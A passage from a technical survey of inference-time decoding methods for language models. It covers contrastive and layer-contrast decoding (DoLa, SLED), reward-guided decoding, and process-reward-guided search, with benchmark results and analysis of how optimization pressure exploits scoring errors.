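Without the filter, a mild contrast helps by suppressing the common mistake, but a stronger one causes the odd token to be chosen. The filter removes the odd token because its probability, 0.05, is less than a tenth of the highest probability, 0.60. The filter can't help when a wrong token is plausible and has a high ratio.

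That limit shows up on real problems. O'Brien and Lewis used the filter in all their tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with LLaMA models as the experts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the amateur.

| β | 7B expert | 13B expert | 30B expert | 65B expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 17.0% | 35.2% | 51.0% |
| 0.25 | 11.5% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 57.7% |
| 0.5 | 13.6% | 22.9% | 43.4% | 56.8% |
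| 1 | 11.0% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 44.6% |

At any position, a larger β never moves the choice to a token with a lower log ratio. As β grows, accuracy rises and then falls, which is the pattern of overoptimization. The hacking threshold is lowest for the largest expert, for which β = 1 does worse than no contrast. O'Brien and Lewis observe that too strong a penalty does more harm when the gap between expert and amateur is wide. The best β also depends on the task. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the 65B model was still improving at β = 1, where it reached 88.0%, compared with 84.2% without contrast.

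The contrast seems to help with some parts of reasoning and hurt others. In a hand check of 100 GSM8K problems at β = 0.5, it reduced missing steps from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, but arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, though these counts are small. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts without reasoning, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9%. Running the small amateur model adds about 3% to the computation, far less than generating several solutions and voting.

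### Using an early layer as the amateur

A second model is unnecessary if the expert's own early layers can serve as the amateur. A technique called the logit lens applies the network's last step, which turns a vector into logits, to an earlier layer. This gives the logits the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) based the decoder in *DoLa* on the idea that early layers mostly settle grammar and later layers add facts. In their example, the prompt asks for the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", grows toward the end of the network. Subtracting an early layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's should therefore favour "Olympia".

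DoLa chooses the early layer afresh for every token. It compares the final distribution P with each candidate layer's distribution Q using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q.

DoLa picks the candidate layer whose predictions diverge most from the final layer's, on the theory that much of the relevant knowledge enters after that layer. The candidates are a range of layers, such as the upper half of the network, that the user selects on a validation set. When Chuang and colleagues traced one answer through LLaMA-7B, the divergence stayed high into the last layers for a name and a date, but became very small from the middle layers onward for words such as "was" and "the".

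The decoder then applies the filter with α = 0.1 and converts the log ratios of the two layers' probabilities into a new distribution with a softmax. After filtering, the final layer's probability affects the result only through this ratio. If two tokens have final-layer probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 and early-layer probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01, their ratios are 3 and 10. DoLa gives the second token a 77% chance even though the full model gives it one-sixth the probability of the first.

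Chuang and colleagues tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems, changed less, rising from 51.2% to 54.0% for the 65B model and falling from 10.8% to 10.5% for the 7B model.

Comparing DoLa with two-model contrast shows why TruthfulQA needs to measure both truthfulness and informativeness. With the 33B model as expert, contrasting two models raised the share of truthful answers from 62.5% to 81.5%. But a refusal to answer counts as truthful, and refusals rose from 38.1% to 62.7%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by only five points, to 36.7%. DoLa cut refusals on the same model to 8.2% and raised the combined share to 49.1%, although the share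 of truthful answers fell.

### Taking one gradient step on the logits

Contrastive decoders need the filter because a log ratio grows without bound as the weaker distribution's probability approaches zero. *SLED* (Self Logits Evolution Decoding; Zhang, Juan and colleagues, 2024) instead builds a target distribution from the layers and moves the output partway toward it.

Training lowers the KL divergence between the distribution of real text and the model's final output. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the change from an early layer's logits to the final ones as a rough step downhill on that divergence. If so, the direction of the step indicates which token the real distribution favours. The decoder works as follows:

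1. It keeps the k tokens with the highest final logits, where k is typically between 5 and 50.
2. For each early layer and each of these tokens, it calculates the direction in which the logits would move if that token were correct. It measures how well this direction matches the actual change, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.
3. It sets negative similarities to zero, squares the rest, and adds them up for each token across all early layers. Rescaled to sum to 1, these totals form the target distribution m, which Zhang and colleagues call the model's latent knowledge.
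4. It takes one gradient step on the final logits to reduce KL(m‖p), where p is the model's output distribution. It sets the logits of all tokens outside the top k to a very low value, such as −1,000.

The third step gives more weight to layers whose change in logits clearly matches one of the tokens. The evidence for the assumption behind this is fairly weak. Zhang and colleagues compared the two directions for thousands of tokens and found that most of the similarities were positive, which means only that the angle between the directions was usually below 90 degrees.

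The gradient step itself has a simple form. With temperature τ, the logarithm of an output probability is

log p(v) = s(v)/τ − log Σ exp(s(u)/τ).

Only the part −Σ m(u) log p(u) of the KL divergence depends on the logits. Its derivative with respect to s(v) is (p(v) − m(v))/τ, because the first term of log p contributes −m(v)/τ and the second contributes p(v)/τ. Gradient descent with step size α moves against this derivative:

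new s(v) = s(v) + (α/τ) × (m(v) − p(v)).

This α is a step size, unrelated to the filter's α. A token's logit rises if its probability is higher under the target than under the output, and falls if it is lower. The difference m(v) − p(v) lies between −1 and 1, so no logit inside the top k can move by more than α/τ.

Suppose the output probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the target is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and α and τ are both 1. The logits change by −0.3, +0.3 and 0. This multiplies the first probability by exp(−0.3) and the second by exp(0.3), giving about 0.37, 0.53 and 0.10 after rescaling. The second token overtakes the first, and the KL divergence from the target falls from 0.21 to 0.07 nats. The logit changes shrink as the output nears the target, so many small steps would end at the target, whereas a log ratio would keep raising the second token's probability. Other decoders do take repeated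 gradient steps.

A single large step can still overshoot. The next table compares the KL divergence after one step in this worked example with the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B on part of FACTOR. FACTOR tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the true continuation of a passage than to false ones. Zhang and colleagues measured these accuracies with k = 10. Greedy decoding scored 52%.

| Step size α | KL divergence in the worked example | Accuracy on FACTOR |
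|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 65.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 64.5% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 68.0% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 60.5% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 50.0% |

Accuracy falls at the step sizes where the worked example overshoots. If overshooting is the cause, this failure differs from overoptimization, because the decoder's own objective gets worse along with the answers.

In the first row, a step size of 0.01 changes each logit by at most 0.01, which can hardly affect any ranking, yet accuracy is already 13.5 points above greedy decoding. Most of the gain on this test therefore probably comes from cutting the vocabulary to ten tokens. Excluded logits are set to −1,000, so one excluded token outweighs everything else in a continuation, and the score depends mainly on how many of these unlikely tokens the continuation contains. Testing the vocabulary cut without the gradient step would show how much the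 layers contribute.

SLED did better than greedy decoding and DoLa across full benchmarks for all three sizes of pretrained LLaMA 2. In the table, TruthfulQA MC1 is the share of questions on which the model assigns the highest probability to the best answer.

| Model | Benchmark | Greedy | DoLa | SLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | TruthfulQA MC1 | 33.2% | 32.6% | 34.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | FACTOR | 58.2% | 62.5% | 67.3% |
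| LLaMA-2-7B | GSM8K | 14.0% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | TruthfulQA MC1 | 33.7% | 26.9% | 35.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | FACTOR | 72.8% | 61.9% | 77.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | GSM8K | 56.3% | 43.4% | 57.1% |

The gains over greedy decoding are large on FACTOR, where the vocabulary cut matters, and at most about 1.5 points on the other two. The comparison also puts DoLa at a disadvantage. For the multiple-choice tests, Zhang and colleagues let DoLa choose among all early layers, although they found that it does worse with more candidates. On GSM8K, they turned off the repetition penalty that Chuang and colleagues had used with DoLa.

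SLED's slowdown also depends on the method it is compared with. With k = 5, it is at most about 2% slower than DoLa. It takes 29% longer per token than greedy decoding on the 7B model and 67% longer on the 70B model.

### Testing layer contrast on other models

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on one family of models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried it on ten models in *Steering off Course*, searching over four ranges of layers and six values of the filter's α. They reported the best setting for each model, a choice that favours DoLa.

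| Model | TruthfulQA MC1, without and with DoLa | FACTOR, without and with DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.26, 0.32 | 58%, 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29, 0.29 | 72%, 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32, 0.32 | 76%, 76% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23, 0.26 | 51%, 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32, 0.32 | 76%, 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39, 0.37 | 69%, 68% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25, 0.25 | 67%, 67% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37, 0.34 | 83%, 82% |
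| Llama 3 70B | 0.35, 0.35 | 85%, 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44, 0.39 | 82%, 82% |

Only the original Llama model gains clearly on both tests, and part of its published gain came from a scoring error. Chuang and colleagues summed log ratios across tokens as if they were log-probabilities. Log ratios are not normalized, so the totals can favour longer or shorter answers regardless of their content. After Da Silva and colleagues corrected this, Llama 7B's score on MC2, the share of probability on correct answers, fell from 0.64 to 0.52, still well above the 0.41 it gets without DoLa.

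Da Silva and colleagues then looked for the reason by tracing the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stay low for most of the network and then shoot up at the same layer. A little algebra shows why this undermines the contrast. DoLa prefers the right token to the wrong one when the following quantity is positive:

log [p_final(right) / p_final(wrong)] − log [p_early(right) / p_early(wrong)].

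The first term compares the probabilities the full model gives the two answers, and the second does the same for the early layer. The contrast adds only the second term. Subtracting it helps if the early layer gives the wrong answer a higher probability. If the early layer gives both answers about the same tiny probability, the second term is close to zero and DoLa reproduces the final layer's ranking. If the tiny probabilities differ by chance, the contrast adds noise to that ranking.

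In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested layer contrast on a harder target, the confident mistakes of instruction-tuned models. They counted a wrong answer to a factual question as confident if its average token probability was at least 0.95. They ran 24 settings on 200 such errors and 200 equally confident correct answers, subtracting an earlier layer's logits, scaled by a strength factor, from the final layer's. The eight settings they list in detail are below.

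| Model | Layer subtracted | Logits | Strength | Errors corrected | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 31 of 32 | Raw | 0.2 | 0% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 31 of 32 | Normalized | 0.5 | 1.5% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 30 of 32 | Normalized | 0.5 | 3.5% | 88.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | Normalized | 0.5 | 11% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 of 36 | Normalized | 0.2 | 2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | Normalized | 0.5 | 4% | 55.5% |
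| Qwen3-8B | 35 of 36 | Raw | 0.2 | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 of 36 | Raw | 0.2 | 2% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that increasing the strength destroys correct answers. The settings at 0.5 tend to lose more correct answers than those at 0.2, but no two rows differ in strength alone. The worst result came at 0.2, in a setting that differs from the first Qwen row only in using raw logits. It kept 1% of correct answers, compared with 100% in the first row. The raw logits of that layer were probably so much larger than the final logits that they dominated even when multiplied by 0.2.

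Their formula also has no plausibility filter, so the result is weak evidence about DoLa as Chuang and colleagues designed it. Adding the filter would protect the correct answers from the contrast but leave most of the errors in place. When the top token has a probability above 0.91, the filter with α = 0.1 removes every other token, so the contrast can't change the choice, whether it is right or wrong.

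The correct answer is often far down the model's ranking of possible next tokens. When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 6 for common facts and 42 for obscure ones. Huang and colleagues argue that contrasting layers can't recover a fact the network never stored.

Other ways of reading the same layers can still be informative. Probes on the middle layers of Mistral-7B and two further-trained versions of it ranked a correct answer above a confident error about 75% to 81% of the time. But these probes only indicate whether an answer is likely to be wrong, and don't supply the correct one.

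### A weak signal or an exploited one

Contrastive decoding can fail because the score carries little information or because the decoder exploits errors in an informative score. Both problems lower accuracy but need different remedies.

*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* gives a condition for when sharpening helps, which can distinguish an uninformative score from one that has been optimized too far. The condition holds for any score r, provided the decoder reweights probabilities by exp(β r). Accuracy rises with β only while δ is positive, where δ is here the average score of correct tokens minus that of incorrect ones. At β = 0, the averages use the base model's probabilities, so δ measures how informative the score is before any optimization. If δ is zero at that point, a weak contrast brings no gain. If δ starts positive and turns negative as β grows, the decoder has moved probability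 onto incorrect tokens that the score rates too highly.

In the three-token example without the filter, δ is positive at first because the contrast penalizes the common mistake. It becomes negative once the odd token has gained enough probability. The GSM8K results for two-model contrast follow the same pattern, with gains at low strength and losses at high strength. Here the remedy is less optimization pressure or a constraint such as the filter.

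For eight of the ten models, DoLa produced no gain on TruthfulQA with any range of layers or filter setting. The traced probabilities suggest that the early layers contained little information about which answer was right. An uninformative score can still reduce accuracy, because DoLa replaces the final layer's probability with the ratio, which makes a good ranking noisier. That may explain why Qwen 2 72B dropped from 0.44 to 0.39. Reducing the optimization pressure would limit the loss but would not produce a gain.

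The evidence on DoLa doesn't directly show whether δ is positive, because the original method has no strength setting that starts from zero. The filter's α only controls how many tokens compete. A direct test would add a strength parameter β to the layer contrast, as O'Brien and Lewis did for two models, and measure accuracy at small values of β.

### Repairing the layer signal

Several later methods try to get a more informative contrast from a single model. PruneCD (2025) builds the amateur by removing some of the model's layers and running the rest, including the last ones, so the weaker distribution comes from a complete forward pass through a pruned network rather than from stopping at an early layer. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) uses many layers at once. It applies linear regression to the path of the logits from lower to higher layers and adjusts the next-token probabilities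 accordingly. Its best gains were 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA, which tests multi-step factual reasoning, and 7.3% on GSM8K. If the logits of right and wrong answers rise together, though, their paths may be too similar for a regression to separate them.

Choosing the layer is still an open problem. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) bases the choice on attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) instead trains a policy to decide during generation when to apply the contrast. This makes sense if the early layers are informative for some tokens but not others.

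The same paper provides a useful check on SLED. Its researchers had to update SLED's code for newer models and asked the original team for help. Their results for LLaMA 2 agreed with the published ones. They chose the step size and the number of tokens for each model by searching on GSM8K, so the scores on that benchmark are probably somewhat optimistic. One of their test questions was whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympics. The outputs from greedy decoding and SLED both correctly said that the games are for athletes with disabilities, but both gave the wrong answer because they left out the fact that Blue has a disability.

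In August 2025, Zhang and colleagues revised their paper to include tests on Gemma, Qwen, Mixtral and gpt-oss models of 1 to 45 billion parameters, and again reported consistent improvements. That is broader support than DoLa had when it appeared. We still need the comparison with a plain top-k cut to judge how much of the improvement comes from contrasting layers.

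## Guiding each step with a scoring model

Contrastive decoders get their score by comparing two next-token distributions. Guided decoding usually relies on a model trained to score text, such as a reward model, and applies it while the answer is still unfinished. For each candidate token v, the decoder predicts how well the finished answer would score if the text continued with v. It then reweights the tokens by the same rule as for whole answers:

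q(v) ∝ p(v) exp(β × predicted final score after v).

As before, β sets the optimization pressure. Here is how it changes the probabilities of three tokens:

| Predicted score | Base probability | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 50% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 34% | 26% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 17% | 63% | 94% |

Suppose the 0.9 is a mistake and the right prediction was 0.1. The third token should then have had an 8% chance at β = 1 and a 0.6% chance at β = 10. The error doubles the token's chance at β = 1, but under the stronger pressure of β = 10 it makes the decoder nearly always pick a token it should almost never pick.

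### From attribute classifiers to value functions

Early guided decoders aimed at a yes-or-no attribute, such as a formal style. FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, uses a classifier that reads an unfinished text and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. Bayes' rule then gives the new token probabilities:

p(v | attribute) ∝ p(v) × p(attribute | text so far, then v).

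This formula has no exponential and no β. If the classifier's estimates for the three tokens were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the tokens would have probabilities of 33%, 42% and 25%. If the classifier were exact, the decoder's outputs would have the same distribution as the base model's outputs that have the attribute.

ARGS (Khanov and colleagues, 2024) replaces the classifier with a reward model trained on human preferences. It adds β times the reward to each candidate token's log-probability, then takes the token with the highest total or samples from the resulting distribution (Rashid, 2026, *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*). The reward model was trained only on complete answers, but ARGS uses it to score partial ones. Controlled decoding (Mudgal and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a value function, a network that predicts the final reward from a fragment. To produce training data,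 the base model completes many fragments and a reward model scores the results. Because the value function learns from one base model's typical completions, developers have to retrain it for each new base model.

### Using the model's response to a prompt

Classifier-free guidance, a technique that began in image generation, needs no separate scoring model. The decoder runs the same language model twice at each position, once with a prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference. Wang and colleagues give the general formula, in which z stands for the logits:

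new logits = z(with) + α × (z(with) − z(without)).

O'Brien and Lewis used the same formula to contrast two models. With two prompts, Bayes' rule gives the difference a meaning:

p(v | prompt, text) / p(v | text) = p(prompt | text, then v) / p(prompt | text).

The denominator on the right is the same for every token, so the ratio ranks tokens by how strongly each one would indicate that the prompt was present. In effect, the language model is its own attribute classifier, and the score is an internal signal.

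Context-aware decoding applies this to a document supplied with a question. Suppose the document corrects an outdated fact. With the document, the model gives the old answer a probability of 0.5, the new one 0.4 and everything else 0.1. Without it, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15. At α = 1, the new answer's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.89. But the score measures only the document's influence, so a false claim in the document would get the same boost.

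Other decoders contrast a normal prompt with a deliberately bad one. Dong, Teleki and Caverlee (2024) mention two examples in *A Survey on LLM Inference-Time Self-Improvement*. One, for image description, uses a bad prompt that tells the model it is "a confused object detector", and the other contrasts a prompt for safe behaviour with its reverse. Like a weak amateur model, the bad prompt has to bring out the faults that the decoder should avoid. It may not do so reliably, as Cheng and colleagues tested a contrast between prompts that made their pretrained model less accurate.

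### Scoring unfinished answers

For a pair of complete answers, one preferred (y₁) and one rejected (y₂), reward-model training usually minimizes

−log σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Fragments never appear in this formula, and Rashid proves that training therefore leaves their scores undetermined. A reward model could fit the data perfectly while giving every fragment a score of zero and adding the whole reward at the last token. A decoder guided by it would copy the base model until the final token, when almost nothing is left to choose.

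Real networks do give fragments varied scores, but the scores may mean little. Rashid took 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, cut most of them short, and asked two people which of each pair looked more promising. The reward model's scores matched their choices for 80% of the pairs of complete summaries. For summaries cut to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, the match was 50%, 43% and 50%, about what guessing would give. These figures are rough because there were only about ten pairs at each length.

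Rashid's proposed remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on fragments as well. It cuts both answers in a pair to the same length and labels the fragment from the preferred answer as the better one. The difference between two fragments' scores then estimates the probability that the first comes from the preferred answer. The labels are noisy because a poor answer can start well. When the base model wrote three new endings for the first half of each rejected summary, the preferred summary outscored them 60% of the time.

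Even so, training on fragments helped. In summarization with GPT-2 Large, the average reward was −0.11 without guidance, 1.57 with ARGS and 2.36 with PARGS, compared with 2.2 for the best of ten complete summaries. A different reward model produced these averages, so they are proxy scores too. GPT-4, used as a stronger evaluator, rated PARGS above ARGS on 73% of summaries and above the best of ten on 55%. In dialogue with Llama-2-7B, it rated PARGS above the best of ten only 36% of the time, with 11% ties. In English–German translation, ARGS lowered the BLEU score from 31.7 to 29.4 and a greedy version of PARGS raised it to 33.2, though the reported spread of about 3.5 points is larger than either change.

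PARGS also seems to have a hacking threshold. With ten candidate tokens per position, the average reward rose from −0.02 at β = 0.5 to 3.88 at β = 2, then fell to 2.65 at β = 2.5. With fifteen candidates, the reward at β = 2 was lower than with ten, but it was still rising at β = 2.5, so the threshold depends on how many tokens the decoder considers.

Developers also have to decide what a fragment's score should measure, since the same opening can lead to good and bad answers. In one of Rashid's examples, opening A leads equally often to an answer worth 6 and an answer worth −6, while opening B always leads to an answer worth 4. Controlled decoding scores a fragment by its average outcome, which is 0 for A and 4 for B, so it favors B and misses the best answer. Rashid's alternative, FaRMA, trains each fragment's score to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. Applying this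 rule through to the end of the answer gives the value of the best possible completion, which is 6 for A and 4 for B.

The right definition depends on how the decoder will continue. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exact guide for sampling from the reweighted distribution over whole answers is the average of exp(β r) over the base model's continuations. At β = 0.1 this average is 1.19 for A and 1.49 for B, so B is the better opening. At β = 1 it is about 202 for A and 55 for B, so A is better. A is riskier, but at high β the decoder will steer away from the bad ending later, provided that the later scores are right. FaRMA's maximum assumes that the decoder always succeeds in doing this. The maximum also tends to be an overestimate, since the highest of many noisy estimates is usually one whose error is upward.

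FaRMA's clearer advantage is speed. It scores the entire vocabulary in one call to the reward model, whereas ARGS and PARGS call the reward model once for every candidate token. With Llama-3.2-1B, FaRMA took 5 minutes to write 100 summaries, while PARGS took 31 minutes. FaRMA's summaries also had a higher average reward (2.05 against 1.56). On UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, PARGS had the higher average reward (−1.01 against −1.20).

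### Searching over reasoning steps

In mathematics, a decoder can choose among whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. A process reward model scores a partial solution after each step, usually as the probability that the reasoning is correct so far or will reach the right answer. Its training labels come either from people marking each step or from having a model finish the solution many times and counting how often it succeeds. The decoder samples several possible next steps, scores them and continues from the best. This is beam search using the process score instead of log-probability.

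Scoring each step is appealing because good steps are much easier to find than good solutions. If each of 20 steps has a 50% chance of being right, only about one complete sample in a million gets them all right. With a scoring model that always identified correct steps, a decoder that sampled ten candidates at each step, 200 in all, would succeed 98% of the time. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for beam search that uses the model's own token probabilities along the way and a reward model only at the end. The method's main computational requirement grows polynomially with length, while existing guarantees for best-of-n can require exponentially many samples.

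Their proof assumes that the right partial answer always has a higher average log-probability than every rival of the same length. He and colleagues construct a case where this assumption fails and a beam of width 1 loses the right answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. The theory therefore strongly supports step-level search only when the score is reliable.

An influential early experiment found both the benefit and the danger of guiding each step with a scoring model. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 competition problems, generating up to 256 solutions per problem. They first tried a process reward model trained on public human labels, but it was easy to exploit, even with best-of-n, probably because the labelled solutions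 came from a different model, GPT-4. So they trained their own on completions from PaLM 2.

With small budgets, beam search clearly beat independent sampling followed by a vote weighted by the process scores, but it often did worse with large ones. On easy problems its accuracy fell as the budget grew from 4 to 256, while on moderately hard problems it stayed ahead. Some of the solutions search favoured ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues suggest that the score is mostly right on easy problems, so further search mainly amplifies its remaining errors. On harder problems, search helps the model find solutions it would rarely sample.

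They also tried lookahead search, which simulates up to three further steps before scoring a candidate. It generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget, which they took as a sign that the strongest optimizer exploits the score most. But a three-step lookahead uses four times as much of the generation budget per beam, so a budget of 256 allows only 64 beams. Some of the gap may come from searching with fewer beams.

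Snell and colleagues nearly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute (16 solutions instead of 64) by choosing the search method according to problem difficulty. That comparison excludes the 2,048 samples per problem they drew to estimate difficulty. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also concluded that the best method depends on difficulty, as well as on the generating model and the process reward model.

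Even with newer and better process reward models, the evidence does not clearly favour search. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the process reward model released with it.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4% |
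| Best of 8 solutions, by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, 4 beams with 6 candidate steps | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Single path, best of 6 candidate steps | 71.6% |
| Single path, best of 20 candidate steps | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |

No search method beat choosing the highest-scoring of eight complete solutions, although the searches generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the model often generated a correct solution that didn't score highest. Trying 20 candidates per step instead of 6 didn't help. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring unfinished solution, completed fewer solutions than the other methods, and this may partly explain its low accuracy.

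Cinquin and colleagues traced the problem to the scores of early steps. The correlation between the process score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Monte Carlo tree search partly avoids this weakness by completing each trial solution and passing only the final score back to earlier steps. It had the best average rank of any tree search, although its average accuracy was slightly lower. The process scores were also less reliable on problem sets unlike those used to train the reward model.

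Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, held the search method fixed and compared two scores. One was perplexity, which is low when the model gives the text a high average probability per token. The other came from Math-Shepherd, a process reward model. They tested three models on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. At width k, each of k partial solutions produced k candidate steps, so the pool grew from 1 candidate at width 1 to 16 at width 4.

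| Model | Score | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process reward | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Process reward | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Process reward | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

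Width 1 is a single sample with no selection, so perplexity-guided search did worse than no search for two of the three models. The averages at width 4 have standard errors of about 3 points, so the size of those drops is uncertain. Search guided by the process reward model improved results for all three models, but Dalal and colleagues did not compare it with best-of-n, the baseline that search failed to beat in Cinquin and colleagues' experiments.

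To explain the results, Dalal and colleagues treat each score as true quality plus random noise of size σ. One candidate among n is right, and its quality is Δ higher than the others'. The best score among the wrong candidates overstates their quality by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), so a wrong candidate outscores the right one on average once n exceeds

1 + exp( Δ² / 2σ² ).

That limit is fewer than three candidates if the quality gap equals the noise, and 16 if the gap is 2.33 times the noise. This explains how a noisy score limits what search can gain, but not how search could do worse than a single sample. In their model, a random pick is right one time in n, and the highest-scoring candidate is always more likely to be right than a random pick. Search can do worse than a single sample only if the score systematically favours wrong steps. Perplexity may do this when a wrong step is fluent and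 predictable.

### How repeated selection compounds errors

A step-level decoder selects among paths at every step, so scoring errors have more chances to affect the result than in best-of-n, which compares only finished answers. The decoder also can't recover a path it has discarded. If each selection keeps the right path 95% of the time, that path survives 20 selections only 36% of the time.

Keeping several paths helps a great deal when the score is good. Qu, Qin and colleagues, in *Calibrate Once, Choose the Beam*, estimate the chance that the right path survives as

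(1 − (1 − p)^k)^L,

where p is the precision of the score on a single step, k is the number of paths kept and L is the average length of a solution. They had Qwen2.5-7B score its own partial routes through mazes and measured p = 0.816. For a 20-step route, the formula gives a 1.7% chance of survival with one path and 88% with three. In their tests, search with three paths solved 98% of the mazes, while voting over ten independent samples solved 9%. The formula treats each extra path as a fresh chance to keep the right one. This is too optimistic if the score has a consistent bias, because the same kind of wrong step can then fill every place. A partial route through a maze is also probably easier to score than half of a proof.

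Small errors in the score can compound even if the decoder never discards anything. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a base model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the target is a random string without c. The score for fragments is exact, except that it is slightly too high when the last letter is a. Suppose the excess is 10%. The decoder then favours a over b by a factor of 1.1 at every position. After 100 letters, a string of all a's is about 14,000 times as likely as a string of all b's, though the two should be equally likely. A decoder that applied the same faulty score only to finished strings would favour those ending in a by a factor of 1.1.

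The reason lies in the rescaling at each step. Let V(y) be the estimated value of fragment y. The guided decoder chooses token v with probability

p(v) V(y, then v) / S(y), where S(y) = Σ p(u) V(y, then u).

The probability of a whole answer is the product of these fractions. If V(y) = S(y) for every fragment, the value in each numerator cancels with the next fraction's denominator, and only the score of the finished answer remains. Exact values satisfy this equation, but separately learned estimates usually don't, so every mismatch stays in the product. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when a value function satisfies the equation, its errors do not grow with the length of the answer, even if it is the value function for a slightly different goal.

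Better training can reduce the reward model's scoring errors. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that high scores for wrong steps do the most damage because they make bad reasoning look good, while low scores for right steps mainly force more exploration. Its remedy is to train the reward model to rank right steps above wrong ones in matched pairs. However, a low score for a right step merely delays the decoder if it can return to that step later, but in beam search it can permanently remove the last correct path.

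VGB, the decoder that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, either adds a token or erases the latest one at each move, with probabilities set by the base model and the estimated values. This backtracking lets it use information that arrives late. If a fragment's score reflects every token except the newest, it can't help choose that token, and ordinary guidance reproduces the base model. One move later, the score does show whether the token was a good choice, and VGB can erase it if it wasn't. If it runs long enough, VGB produces finished answers in exactly the target proportions, even if its scores for fragments are imperfect. This guarantee requires the right score for finished answers. If that score is wrong, backtracking brings the decoder closer to the wrong target. VGB outperformed simpler guided samplers at generating balanced brackets and Python test cases.

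## Changing an answer by gradient steps during generation

Guided decoders choose among tokens or steps that the base model proposes. A gradient-based decoder instead computes how small changes in the answer would affect the score, then adjusts the answer to raise it. SLED takes one such step on each token's logits. Other decoders take repeated steps, often to raise a reward model's score. These decoders can find good answers that the base model would almost never sample, but they can also find bad answers that the scorer overrates.

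### Making text differentiable

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but text is discrete, with nothing between "plus" and "times", so the decoder uses a continuous stand-in. A network first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, so a decoder can feed it a weighted average of embeddings instead of a single token's embedding. The weights are computed by applying a softmax to logits, which the gradient steps adjust. Some decoders adjust the embeddings or the activations directly.

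Let p(v) be the weight on token v, and let g(v) be the rate at which the score rises with that weight. The derivative of the score with respect to the token's logit is

p(v) × ( g(v) − Σ p(u) g(u) ).

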